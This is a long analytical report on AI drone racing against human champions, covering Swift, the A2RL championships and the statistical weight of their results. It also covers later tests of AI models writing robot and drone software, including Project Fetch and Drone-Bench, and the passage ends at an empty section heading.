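Swift estimated its position much as Zurich's AlphaPilot drone had, using gate corners to correct the drift in its visual-inertial odometry. A tracking camera supplied the odometry 100 times a second, and a neural network took about 40 milliseconds to find the corners in each image. The software matched each gate in view to the nearest one on its map of the track, then calculated where the drone must be for the corners to appear where they did. Lead developer Elia Kaufmann had marked gates by hand in tens of thousands of images to train the network, according to Michigan Public's *An AI quadcopter has beaten human champions at drone racing* (2023).

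A second, much smaller network, the control policy, turned the position estimate into commands. It took in 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and 4 for its previous command. It output the same four quantities that human racing pilots control: total thrust and the rate of rotation around each of three axes.

The policy learned by trial and error in the simulator. At each step, it received a reward:

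reward = progress + view + smoothness − crash penalty

The reward favours progress towards the next gate, a clear view of it, and gentle commands. The penalty for hitting a gate or leaving the permitted area is 5. Kaufmann and colleagues ran 100 simulated drones in parallel for a total of 100 million steps. This took 50 minutes on one workstation and amounted to about 23 days of simulated flying.

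### Corrections from 50 seconds of real flight

Training in the simulator alone was not enough, because the real drone moved slightly differently from the simulated one and its position estimates contained errors that the simulator lacked.

To measure both problems, the team had an early version of the policy fly the real track for about 50 seconds, using motion capture for its position, while the onboard sensors recorded. They compared estimates from the sensors with the motion capture data to find the error in Swift's position estimate around the track. They then compared the drone's real accelerations with the simulated ones to find the error in the simulator's physics.

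The position errors varied from flight to flight, so the team fitted a statistical model that could generate similar errors. The physics errors were much more repeatable, and the simulator corrected them by looking up the five most similar moments in the recordings. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator and flew the races without motion capture.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the value of these corrections in simulation. They compared Swift with two other learned policies and with a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. All four finished the track when the simulator used simple physics and exact positions. When the team made either the physics or the positions realistic, only Swift completed a lap. Only Swift had learned from real flights, so the team gave the others Swift's model of the position errors. They then got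 further, but only Swift finished reliably. This comparison is closer to an uplift assessment than the races are, because the team kept the task the same and changed how it produced the controller.

### Twenty-five races in a hangar

The races took place in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport, near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Challenge Accepted*. A professional pilot from outside the team designed the track, which had seven square gates and a lap of 75 metres. Its hardest part was the Split-S, in which the drone flies through an upper gate, then dives in a half-loop through the gate below.

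Swift's opponents were Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion; Thomas Bitmatta, two-time winner of the MultiGP International Open World Cup; and Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion. Each pilot had a week to practise on the track. In a race, Swift and one pilot's drone took off from podiums at a sound signal, and the first to complete three laps won. A pilot who crashed could carry on if the drone still flew. If both drones crashed and could not continue, the one that had got further won.

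| Opponent | Races | Swift won | Swift lost | Swift's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanover | 9 | 5 | 4 | 56% | 27–81% |
| Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 3 | 57% | 25–84% |
| Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 3 | 67% | 35–88% |
| All three | 25 | 15 | 10 | 60% | 41–77% |

Swift lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. Kaufmann and colleagues don't break down the pilots' 15 losses this way, so some of Swift's wins may have come because the pilot crashed.

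Later races make this plausible. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced Schaepper against a newer Zurich system on the same track layout. In five one-on-one races, he completed an average of 53% of the distance before crashing or finishing. He told the researchers that falling behind early often forces a pilot to take more risks.

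Kaufmann and colleagues write in the same paper that Swift led from start to finish in every race it completed. That is hard to reconcile with two losses for being slower, unless Swift failed to finish those two races. They have released recordings of the drones' positions, which an outside analyst could use to check.

### Fifteen wins are compatible with even odds

Swift won 15 of 25 races, which gives a 95% interval of about 41% to 77% for its overall win rate. If Swift and the pilots had been evenly matched, Swift would have won at least 15 races about 21% of the time. It would have needed at least 18 wins to rule out even odds at the usual 5% threshold.

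If Swift's true win rate was 60%, the organisers would have needed about 200 races for an 80% chance of showing that the rate was above 50%, and a series that long would have been impractical. The results against individual pilots are even less certain. Swift's best record was against Schaepper, but with nine races or fewer per pilot, the table can't show which of the three was hardest to beat.

Even the 41–77% range is probably too narrow for predicting how Swift would do against champions in general. It assumes that races are independent and that the odds are the same in each, although a pilot can learn from one race to the next. It is also based on only three pilots. The results do support the more modest claim by Kaufmann and colleagues that Swift won several races against each champion and set the fastest race time.

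### What the lap times add

Swift's fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human race, which Vanover flew. The University of Zurich describes this as a lead over a single lap, but the paper reports it for a three-lap race and gives a single-lap difference of 0.16 seconds.

*On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025), a paper about later races without motion capture, reports a smaller difference based on the Swift recordings, with a best lap of 5.11 seconds for Swift and 5.19 for the humans. Some frames are missing from the recordings, which may explain why the difference is smaller. Swift's lead over one lap was therefore between 1.5% and 3%.

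Swift got ahead with a lower top speed than the human pilots. Bosello and colleagues calculated a peak of 19.4 metres per second for Swift and 21.5 for the humans. In the fastest races, Swift had the highest average speed and flew the shortest path. It gained time at the start and in tight turns, while the pilots were faster on some other parts of the track.

The lap times are better evidence of Swift's speed than the win count because there were far more laps than races. The team recorded 483 laps by Swift and between 331 and 469 by each pilot, in practice and in races. Swift's laps were faster on average and varied less. The averages exaggerate its advantage, though, because the pilots sometimes chose to fly slowly and Swift always flew as fast as it could. Comparing the best laps avoids that problem and shows a small lead for Swift.

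Lap times also leave out crashes, as FLA's average speeds did. Swift's 483 laps include only 115 sequences of three consecutive laps, while Vanover's 331 laps include 221. (Sequences can overlap, so a six-lap flight contains four.) These counts imply that Swift's unbroken stretches averaged at most about 2.6 laps, less than a full three-lap race. Some may have ended in a crash, others in a planned landing or a gap in the recording. The published counts don't separate these cases, so they can't show how often Swift would have completed three laps when flying alone.

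### Were the races fair?

The drones were well matched. Each weighed 870 grams and could produce thrust about 4.1 times its weight. The pilots' drones carried ballast in place of Swift's computer and tracking camera. Swift and the pilots differed more in what they could sense and how quickly they could react.

| Difference | Swift | Human pilots | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between sensing and acting | 40 ms | 220 ms on average | Swift |
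| Sense of acceleration | Onboard sensor | None, because they are not in the aircraft | Swift |
| Camera images per second | 30 | 120 | Pilots |
| Knowledge of the track | Map of gate positions | Memory and sight | Probably Swift |
| After a crash | No training in recovery | Could often fly on | Pilots |

At 20 metres per second, a drone travels 0.8 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.4 metres in 220. Whether this difference in reaction time makes the race unfair depends on what the organiser wants to know. Quick reactions are a strength of autonomous flight, so they belong in a test of whether a drone can beat a human, but they make it harder to tell whether Swift chooses a better path than a champion does.

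Swift also took off an average of 120 milliseconds before the pilots. If the race times ran from the start signal, that head start could account for about a quarter of its half-second lead. Geles and colleagues addressed this in their races by making the autonomous drones wait a random 50 to 250 milliseconds after the signal.

Their results show how much the start can matter. When each flew alone, the newer system's best three-lap time was 1.04 seconds faster than Schaepper's, and its best first lap was 1.09 seconds faster. Almost all its advantage could therefore have come from the first lap. The starts were not quite equal, because the autonomous drones started from a hover and Schaepper preferred to launch from a podium. Once both were at speed, their best laps were only 0.09 seconds apart, at 5.10 and 5.19 seconds.

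The newer system nevertheless won all five one-on-one races. It had trained against other drones and received its opponent's position and speed from motion capture. Swift did not know where its opponent was and took the same risks whether leading or trailing, while a human with a clear lead could slow down to avoid a crash. The number of wins therefore depends heavily on how well each side avoids crashing, and a small difference in speed can accompany either a 60% win rate or a perfect one.

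Whether the practice was fair is harder to decide. The pilots had a week on the track, on top of years of racing. Swift had simulated flying and a physics model fitted to data from the same track, and Kaufmann and colleagues liken this to the pilots' training. But motion capture gave Swift's developers an exact record of its errors, and the pilots had no equivalent.

Swift's races were still a fairer test than a separate set of time trials against the same three pilots that month. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) reports that an autonomous drone beat all three in those trials, but the drone received near-perfect position data from motion capture in flight.

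### A champion on one track

Swift's perception software relied on the track looking as it had in training, and the University of Zurich reports that the drone failed when there was too much light in the room. Leonard Bauersfeld, one of the developers, told Michigan Public that Swift would crash if a rival accidentally bumped it. In *Drone-racing champions outpaced by AI*, a commentary published alongside the paper, de Croon (2023) added wind and less clearly defined gates to the problems that a drone would have to handle to beat humans anywhere.

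Swift would probably have failed on a new track layout, even in perfect light. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) followed Swift's approach and trained policies on single tracks. When they tested these policies in simulation on 40 unfamiliar tracks, the success rate was 0.0%. One policy crashed after the researchers added a gate on the path it was already flying, although it didn't need to change course. Another turned the wrong way at the first gate because its training track had required that turn.

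Green and colleagues conclude that such policies effectively memorise one trajectory. They did not test Swift, but the policies they tested had exact position data, which should have made the task easier for them than for Swift.

A single policy trained on many tracks succeeded in 69.8% of its attempts on tracks outside its training set. On four tracks designed by humans, it was 14.5% slower than policies trained for each track. Swift's lead over the best human lap was 3% at most, so a similar loss of speed would have put it well behind the champions.

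Human pilots adapt much more easily. According to Green and colleagues, even non-experts can usually complete an unseen track on their first attempt, though the paper does not test this. *Autonomous Drone Racing* says experts can adapt to a new track within minutes.

Swift's developers could have prepared it for another track too. The basic training took less than an hour, but they would also have needed a map of the gates and new flights under motion capture to repeat their corrections. The races in Dübendorf tested how fast Swift and the human pilots could fly after thorough preparation, not how quickly they could adapt to a new track at an hour's notice.

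### How hard was Swift to build?

The 50 minutes of training is computing time and does not include writing the simulator, labelling the images, building the drones or trying methods that failed. Kaufmann and colleagues do not report how many hours that work took. They also had a head start, since Swift's gate detector came from the AlphaPilot work and its airframe from an existing research design.

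Swift's 15 race wins don't measure how long its six authors took to build it. No other team tried to build a rival system under the same conditions, so the results can't show whether less experienced programmers could have done the same. Kaufmann and colleagues published pseudocode but withheld the full source code to guard against misuse, so anyone trying to reproduce Swift has to write much of the software themselves.

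## Did AI still beat champions without motion capture?

Swift raced without motion capture, but its developers had used motion capture beforehand to correct the simulator. In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) and Drone Champions League held a championship that banned motion capture altogether. Software from MAVLab, the Delft team that had won AlphaPilot, beat three former world champions in a knockout tournament. At the second championship, in January 2026, a human champion beat the fastest AI drone five heats to four.

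AI can therefore beat champions without motion capture. It is much less clear how often it would win, because the two championships included few heats between AI drones and humans, and crashes decided many of those heats.

### The rules in April 2025

Every team received a standard drone weighing just under a kilogram, with one forward-facing camera and a sensor that measured acceleration and rotation. The hall had no tracking system. Bahnam and colleagues, who wrote MAVLab's MonoRace software, report that the organisers prohibited external aids at any stage, so teams also had to practise and tune their software without them. Teams could not modify the track or measure it precisely.

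The track had 11 square gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, in a hall of 100 by 30 metres. The drones flew two laps. The clock ran from the first pass through gate 1 to the second pass through gate 11, so a quick take-off, which may have helped Swift, did not improve the time.

Teams knew the course before the event. *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page by MRS, a Czech research group that competed, says they had track maps and training data in advance. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that MonoRace had no preloaded map, but Bahnam and colleagues describe software that relied on a map of the gates. Teams also practised on the official track for 30 to 60 minutes on most of the ten days before the event, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han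 and colleagues, 2025), an account by the South Korean team KAIST.

KAIST also describes a climbing section called the "ladder-up", which only two teams managed in a practice session that January. The organisers removed it from the final track. It would have separated those two teams from the rest without showing how the rest compared with each other.

The championship had four events, each with its own way of scoring.

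| Event | Task | What counted | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | Two laps, alone on the track | Fastest time in 15-minute sessions | MAVLab |
| AI vs Human | Two laps, one drone against another | Winning the heat, over three knockout rounds | MAVLab |
| Multi-Drone Race | Two laps, four AI drones at once | Finishing order in a single race | TII Racing |
| Drag Race | An 83-metre straight with four gates, including a choice between two in the middle | Time in a single attempt | MAVLab |

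Sources give different dates for the races. Bahnam and colleagues place them on 11 and 12 April 2025. The team's own announcement, MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*, gives Saturday 14 April, but the 14th was a Monday. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, dates the win to November 2025, which is too late because the European Space Agency had already reported it in July (ESA, 2025). DeGeurin was writing in October 2026, when the journal *Science Robotics* published the MonoRace paper.

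### How MonoRace used the gates instead

MonoRace worked out its position from the gates it saw and used its motion sensor to track its movement between sightings. It did not use the kind of visual-inertial odometry that Swift used.

The camera took 90 images a second. For each one, the software predicted where the gates should appear and cropped the image to the area around the two nearest usable gates. This let it examine distant gates at full resolution without processing the whole image. On the team's three fastest flights, cropping found 36% more gate corners than shrinking the image did.

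A neural network then marked the pixels that belonged to a gate. The team trained it on about 3,500 artificial images and 500 real ones. The software fitted straight lines along the gate's edges and used the points where the lines crossed as the corners, so a smudged corner had little effect. It then calculated the drone's position from the corners and the map.

When two gates were in view, the software used both in one calculation. This makes it easier to tell a sideways shift from a turn, which can look similar when only one distant gate is visible. In one of the team's examples, adding one corner of a second gate changed the estimated heading by about two degrees.

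The control network took in 24 numbers, including the drone's position relative to the next gate, its speed and the speed of each motor. With three layers of 64 artificial neurons, it was small enough to run on the flight controller. MAVLab trained it by trial and error in a simulator that changed the drone's physical properties at random, mostly by 30% to 50%. This trained the network to cope with many slightly different drones, whereas Swift's developers had measured how their real drone differed from the simulated one. MAVLab still used flight recordings to set the typical values of those properties.

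The camera's angle was a harder problem. The camera sat on a flexible mount that shifted after crashes and repairs. If the camera points two degrees away from where the software assumes, a gate 20 metres ahead appears about 70 centimetres out of place, nearly half the width of its 1.5-metre opening.

MAVLab used the gates to correct this too. After a crash or repair, the team flew the track with one of its safer controllers. A program then drew each gate where it should have appeared in the recorded images and compared the drawing with the pixels the network had marked:

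overlap = area covered by both shapes ÷ area covered by either

The program adjusted the assumed camera angles to maximize the average overlap. In a simulation that started with two-degree errors, the overlap rose from 0.83 to 0.91 and the angles ended within a degree of the true ones. On real flight data, the overlap rose from 0.64 to 0.78 and the angles came within a degree of those from a standard calibration tool.

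This is a cheap substitute for motion capture, but a high overlap shows only that the camera angles, position estimates and gate map agree with each other. They could still contain errors. For example, if a gate stood slightly off its mapped position, the program might choose a slightly wrong camera angle that hides part of the error.

### Three champions beaten, none with a finishing time

In the knockout tournament, the best AI drones raced the best pilots from a human race held in the same hall. The pilots flew the same design of drone by remote control. The table gives the organisers' times, as published by Bahnam and colleagues. M16 and M17 are two of MAVLab's controllers. The pilot Platonair won the remaining quarter-final.

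| Round | Winner | Winner's time | Loser | Loser's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | MAVLab (M17) | 17.18 s | Vicent, human | None |
| Quarter-final | Killian, human | 24.07 s | KAIST, AI | None |
| Quarter-final | Yuki, human | 23.06 s | Fly4Future, AI | None |
| Semi-final | MAVLab (M16) | 16.59 s | Killian, human | None |
| Semi-final | Yuki, human | 20.74 s | Platonair, human | None |
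| Third place | Platonair, human | 19.14 s | Killian, human | 19.71 s |
| Final | MAVLab (M16) | None | Yuki, human | None |

MAVLab's best time, 16.56 seconds in the semi-final against Killian, is the drone's own estimate. The organisers measured that run by radio at 16.59 seconds.

None of the three champions who lost to MAVLab has a finishing time. The loser of the third-place race does have one, so a missing time probably means the drone did not finish. In the final, neither drone has a time. Bahnam and colleagues don't explain how the organisers chose the winner, and neither does MAVLab's announcement. The organisers may have favoured the drone that got further, as in Swift's races, but this is a guess.

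The times suggest that MAVLab's drone was faster as well as luckier. Its semi-final run was 2.5 seconds quicker than the best human time in the tournament, a lead of 13%, while Swift's lead over one lap was at most 3%. But the human pilots did not always have a reason to hurry. Killian and Yuki took 23 to 24 seconds against AI drones that failed to finish, while Killian and Platonair both finished in under 20 seconds when they raced each other.

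Three wins from three heats is also a small sample. A drone with even odds in each heat would win all three one time in eight. Only one team achieved this, as the KAIST and Fly4Future drones both lost to humans in the first round.

### A fast controller or a reliable one

MAVLab trained several controllers for the competition and named each after its fastest real-world time, rounded down to the second. M16 was the fastest and M23 the most reliable. M23 completed 38 of 43 flights (88.4%), and most of its failures came from development problems or hardware.

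M17, which won the Grand Challenge, completed five of seven flights, or 71%. Bahnam and colleagues describe a clear trade-off between speed and robustness. These figures are consistent with that, but seven flights are too few to establish it. Even if M17 had been exactly as reliable as M23, it would have done this badly about a fifth of the time.

The choice of controller could have changed the result against humans. M23 needed at least 23 seconds, so it would have lost to Platonair's 19.14 seconds or Yuki's 20.74 seconds. MAVLab had to accept more risk to fly faster than the champions. With M23, it might still have won some heats in which its opponents did not finish, but they may have crashed because they were chasing a faster drone.

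Each event also rewarded a different balance of speed and reliability. With three attempts at a time trial, M17's success rate would give it a 98% chance of finishing at least once, so the team gives up little by choosing speed. M17's chance of finishing three heats in a row would be 36%, compared with 69% for M23.

The times of MAVLab's own controllers differed by about seven seconds, far more than its lead over the humans. In an uplift assessment, two equally skilled groups could record very different times just because one preferred to fly safely. An assessor who looked only at finishing times might attribute that difference to the AI model instead of the teams' attitudes to risk.

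### Simulation predicted the times but missed the crashes

MAVLab ran each controller 100 times in its simulator, varying the drone's properties, such as motor strength and air resistance, by up to 30%. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones.

The simulated success rates were much less useful. All the controllers, fast or slow, completed about 90% of their simulated runs, and M16, the fastest, completed 94%. On those figures, the team would have had no reason to think M23 was the safer choice.

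Lap time depends mostly on thrust, air resistance and the path, all of which the simulator modelled well. Crashes often began with a wrong position estimate, and the simulator did not accurately reproduce the errors of camera-based estimation. Such errors may be rare, but one can end a run while hardly affecting the average time of the runs that finish.

M17's two crashes show how a drone can lose track of its position without motion capture. MAVLab's drone could accelerate at up to 7 g, and vibration pushed the readings beyond the accelerometer's limit of 16 g. Past that limit, the sensor gave erratic values and the position estimate quickly went wrong. The team added a check that compared each reading with the acceleration predicted by its model of the drone, and used the prediction when the two differed too much.

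Before this change, M17 completed two of four flights, and afterwards it completed all three. A controller that still crashed half the time would complete three in a row one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence. The recordings from the failed flights are more convincing, because the new method correctly showed the drone heading into the gate when the team used it to process them.

The organisers' hardware caused crashes too. A long camera cable bent under acceleration and picked up electrical interference, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images on ten recorded flights. Two of those flights crashed. On another, half the images were corrupted, but MonoRace completed two laps because it ignored damaged areas and rejected corners that did not fit its position estimate.

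Standard drones can also differ. Bahnam and colleagues found that the quality of the motion sensor varied between them. Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition* describes a team that built a drone to the competition's specifications, then received another drone in Abu Dhabi built to the same specifications. The team's software ran on the second drone, but the delays in the sensor readings varied too much. If one group in an uplift assessment happened to get worse drones, the effect of the hardware could be mistaken for an effect of the AI model.

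### Third place at less than half the speed

KAIST finished third in the Grand Challenge in 36.8 seconds, while MAVLab won in about 17 seconds, according to the organisers' release on Business Wire. Both teams flew the same type of drone, so the gap came mainly from the software and how hard each team was willing to push it.

Azhari and colleagues chose methods they could deploy quickly and improve between flights. Like Swift, their drone used the gates to correct its visual-inertial odometry. It followed a path calculated before the race, which turned the camera early towards the next gate to keep it in view. This made position estimates more reliable but could slow the drone.

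On three flights of the final track, the odometry alone had a typical error of about 1.25 metres, and gate corrections reduced this to about 0.5 metres. The team had no tracking system to record the true path, so they reconstructed it afterwards from onboard recordings and checked it by eye against the known gate positions. This is good evidence that the corrections helped, but the drone's true error may have been larger because the reconstruction used the same camera and motion sensor as the odometry.

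KAIST's time improved in each round, from 44.3 to 39.0 to 36.8 seconds. Only the best run counted, so in its last session the team tried a planned top speed of 14 metres per second, which it had never tested. The drone completed the first lap a second faster than before and then crashed into the first gate of the second lap.

The team's measurements suggest the drone had little room for error. On the faster attempt, it was on average 46 centimetres from its planned position, up from 35 on the run that took third place. A drone about 30 centimetres wide has only 60 centimetres to spare on either side when it passes through the centre of a gate. Part of the error is along the direction of flight, where it does no harm, but errors in sharp turns were larger than the average.

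### Why four drones at once changed the ranking

The eight best teams from the Grand Challenge flew the multi-drone race in two groups of four. None had software for avoiding other drones. In the faster group, TII Racing won, KAIST came second and MAVLab third. Only two of the eight drones completed the course, both in the faster group.

MAVLab lost because its drone soon came up behind slower drones, could not detect them and flew into one. It had taken off first and flew more than twice as fast as the slowest drones. KAIST used its Grand Challenge settings and relied on differences in speed to keep the drones apart. It finished in 37.2 seconds, less than half a second slower than when it flew alone.

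The race therefore measured something the time trial did not, but poorly. A drone's result depended on where the three others were, and each group raced only once. With different opponents, the same software might have won or crashed. This would be a serious problem in an uplift assessment, because one participant's mistake could ruin another's run.

The ranking changed in a similar way in January 2026. TII Racing was fastest when flying alone, but MAVLab won the main multi-drone race, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). Dajani describes a four-drone race in which two drones clipped gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course and only one finished.

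### The same system with and without a measured arena

TII Racing belongs to Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, where Bosello and colleagues had developed and tested an earlier system in an arena with motion capture. They also tested it in a larger hangar without motion capture, where they built a close copy of Swift's track. The drone carried a stereo tracking camera, which gave it more sensor data than the A2RL drones had.

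Its strongest human opponent was Minchan Kim, a South Korean world champion.

| Arena | Flown by | Average lap | Best lap | Laps | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | AI, with motion capture in flight | 4.44 s | 4.39 s | 21 | 0 |
| Measured | AI, onboard sensors only | 4.65 s | 4.40 s | 6 | 0 |
| Measured | Kim | 4.71 s | 3.84 s | 196 | 5 |
| Unmeasured | AI, onboard sensors only | 6.02 s | 5.92 s | 45 | 4 |
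| Unmeasured | Kim | 5.80 s | 5.05 s | 63 | 2 |

The first two rows give the cleanest estimate of how much motion capture helps in flight, because the track and the drone were the same. Motion capture shortened the average lap by 0.21 seconds, or about 5%, but barely changed the best lap. Only six laps were flown using onboard sensors, so even the average saving is uncertain.

By average lap time, the AI narrowly beat Kim in the measured arena and lost to him in the hangar. These results are weak evidence that the AI needed motion capture to win, because its lead in the measured arena depended on one slow lap by Kim. That lap took 15.75 seconds, more than three times his average. Without it, his average drops to about 4.65 seconds, the same as the AI's, and his best lap was much faster.

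The two tracks also had different shapes, so we can't attribute the change in the gap between Kim and the AI to the missing measurements alone. Bosello and colleagues did still map the hangar's gates to within a few centimetres with a surveying instrument, which A2RL's ban on precise measurement would have prohibited.

The crash counts are also easy to misread. Bosello and colleagues credit the AI with a clear reliability advantage in the measured arena, where it flew 27 laps without a crash. But Kim crashed about once every 39 laps, and at that rate he would have had an even chance of flying 27 laps cleanly. In the hangar, three of the AI's four crashes were collisions with Kim during head-to-head races, and he kept flying after two of them.

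The choice of pilot mattered more than the arena. Two other professionals flew in the measured arena and averaged 6.51 and 7.71 seconds, far behind both Kim and the AI, so the same drone would have looked clearly superhuman against either of them.

### Kim against TII Racing in January 2026

At the second A2RL championship, TII Racing set the fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds, and MAVLab followed with 12.832. These times can't be compared with the first season's. MonoRace had flown two laps in 16.56 seconds, so either the course or the timing method must have changed. The head of ASPIRE, which organises the championship, said that teams had become faster and more consistent, but the published times are not enough to check this.

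Kim then met TII Racing's drone in a best-of-nine final. He often let it take an early lead and flew cleanly behind it, waiting for a mistake. Each won four of the first eight heats. In the ninth, the AI drone hit a gate and could not recover, and Kim won.

A nine-heat match is a better test than a single race. A side with a 60% chance of winning each heat wins a best-of-nine match 73% of the time. But TII Racing won four of the nine heats, or 44%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 73%. That is consistent with a drone that usually loses to Kim or one that usually beats him.

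As of early December 2026, A2RL does not appear to have held another drone championship or a rematch. Its more recent events include a September car race at Imola, Italy, according to the Singapore university NTU (2026).

Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, told Dajani that the main difference was the ability to recover. Kim's drone had fallen during the match and kept flying, while the AI drone could not continue after a crash. Unfamiliar lighting could also confuse the AI drone's camera, and the air from a nearby drone could disturb its sensors. Kim felt the turbulence too and tried to keep his distance. The AI had the fastest lap in the time trial, where it flew alone on a clear track, but lost the match in conditions that the time trial did not test.

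## How are AI models themselves now tested on robots and drones?

The drones in these races flew on software that teams had spent months or years developing. AI models can now write much of this software, and since 2025 several groups have tested how well they do it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first compared people working with and without a model. Most later tests measure what a model achieves alone. These tests are much easier to repeat than a flight contest, but they include few real flights and do not measure uplift, which is how much a model improves people's results.

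### Eight researchers and two robot dogs

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) used four-legged robots instead of drones. In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. They worked in two randomly assigned teams of four, and only one team could use Claude.

The day had three phases and eight tasks. The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to it, read its camera and lidar, and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself. Anthropic wanted tasks hard enough to fill a day but not so hard that both teams got stuck, which would have hidden any uplift.

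The team with Claude completed seven tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. There was only one team on each side, so other differences between the teams could explain some or all of the gap. Neither team's robot fetched the ball autonomously, although the one programmed with Claude could find it, walk up to it and push it around.

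Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There are several ways to connect, and some of the online advice is wrong. That advice led the team without Claude to reject the easiest method, and the team still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, which probably reduced the final difference between the teams, because its later tasks required the connection.

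The choice of participants probably increased the difference. All eight used Claude every day at work, and those who lost access said it felt strange. Anthropic expects a smaller difference among people less familiar with AI.

The timings also don't measure the quality of the programs. The team without Claude finished its steering program sooner, but the operator had to steer from occasional still images. The other team's program provided live video, which made the robot much easier to steer.

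Like FLA's average speeds, the time comparison excludes failures. Only the team with Claude managed to write a program that detected the ball, and it took them 83 minutes. The claim that Claude halved the time excludes this task, although it is the clearest difference between the teams.

### Ten months later, without the people

In Phase two, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, the programming tasks to do alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and its moves to the next task. The table shows Opus 4.7's average over three trials.

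| | Team without Claude, 2025 | Team with Claude, 2025 | Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| Those four tasks and detecting the ball | Not completed | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Autonomous fetching | Failed | Failed | Failed |

On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 was about 19 times faster than the team with Claude and 38 times faster than the team without it. In August 2025, Opus 4.1, the best Claude model at the time, could not even connect to the robot on its own.

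Phase two measured what a model can do rather than uplift, because no people attempted the tasks with Opus 4.7. But the results suggest that uplift has grown. In 2025, access to Claude saved a team 180 minutes on the four tasks, while someone who handed those tasks to Opus 4.7 would save about 350. Only an experiment with people can show whether novices would do that or would interrupt the model and pursue their own ideas.

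Three trials also give little evidence of reliability. A model that succeeds at a task 70% of the time would still succeed in all three trials about a third of the time. Ilie and colleagues do report that the times varied little, apart from one slow attempt at detecting the ball, which they attribute to the model's choice of an outdated algorithm.

The model failed at the last step for much the same reason as the people had. It could move the robot behind the ball but could not control the push well enough to bring the ball back. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the robot to fetch, so the task was possible with that hardware.

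### An AI-written control station on a real drone

*Robot builds a robot's brain* (Burke, 2025) describes a project from the same summer that put AI-written code on a real drone. AI models wrote all the code for a control station that shows the drone on a map and sends it to points the user clicks. The work took about two weeks of human time. Burke compares this with earlier hand-written versions, which several generations of students had spent years writing.

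The difference is striking, but it doesn't cleanly measure how much the models helped, because Burke already knew from the earlier versions what the program should do, while the students had to work much of that out. He also switched between Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT when one kept failing, so the result can't be credited to a particular model.

The control station also covers little of the software a racing team has to write, because it used satellite positioning and an existing flight controller. Burke thought the models of summer 2025 could not write a flight controller's software from scratch, which runs to around a million lines.

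### Five sub-tasks in a simulated office

Drone-Bench tests whether AI models can write the software for a whole task, in which a drone has to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, created the test in 2026 in consultation with Anthropic. Anthropic says these abilities are worth monitoring because they could serve search and rescue or abusive surveillance.

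The models write programs that fly the drone rather than steering it directly. In an online discussion of the benchmark, *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, Andon Labs says it also considered letting models give commands such as "go forward 3m" one at a time, but the drone moved too slowly to follow anyone and the models were bad at it.

Andon Labs divided the task into five sub-tasks and reproduced each in a simulator. A model completes a sub-task if its program scores at least as well as a baseline program. The last column shows the best results of Claude Fable 5, the strongest of the first 15 models tested.

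| Sub-task | What the program has to do | Fable 5's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn video of the office into a 3D model and an obstacle map | About 47% of the baseline |
| Localize | Work out where the drone is on the map | Reached the baseline |
| Navigate | Plan and fly a path between rooms | Reached the baseline |
| Detect | Find the right person in the video | Reached the baseline |
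| Follow | Keep that person in view at a steady distance | Reached the baseline |

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ranged from GPT-4o to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models generally got further on every sub-task. They did best at detecting and following, and worst at reconstructing the office and locating the drone in it.

Fable 5 also did some of its own testing before submitting a program. In one case, it built a rough copy of the simulated environment and used it to find simple bugs. In another, it used the lines between floor tiles to estimate the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees. An error of four degrees would misplace an object five metres away by about 35 centimetres, so this was a useful first estimate but not a precise calibration.

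### The best of ten runs and the average

In ten simulated runs, Fable 5 reached the baseline at least once on four of the five sub-tasks, but its average score did so on only three. Anthropic found that average scores trailed the best scores by about six months, so Fable 5's average roughly matched the best single runs from the start of 2026.

As in the virtual qualifiers, the best of several runs overstates how reliable a model is now, though it is a useful early sign of what models may soon do consistently.

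An average can also mislead, because one extreme run can decide whether a model passes. If a model scores 95% of the baseline on nine runs and 150% on one, its average is 100.5% and it passes, although it fell short nine times. A second model that scores 105% on nine runs and zero on one averages 94.5% and fails, although it beat the baseline nine times. A success rate, meaning the share of runs that beat the baseline, would rank the two correctly, with 10% for the first and 90% for the second.

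### From the simulator into a wall

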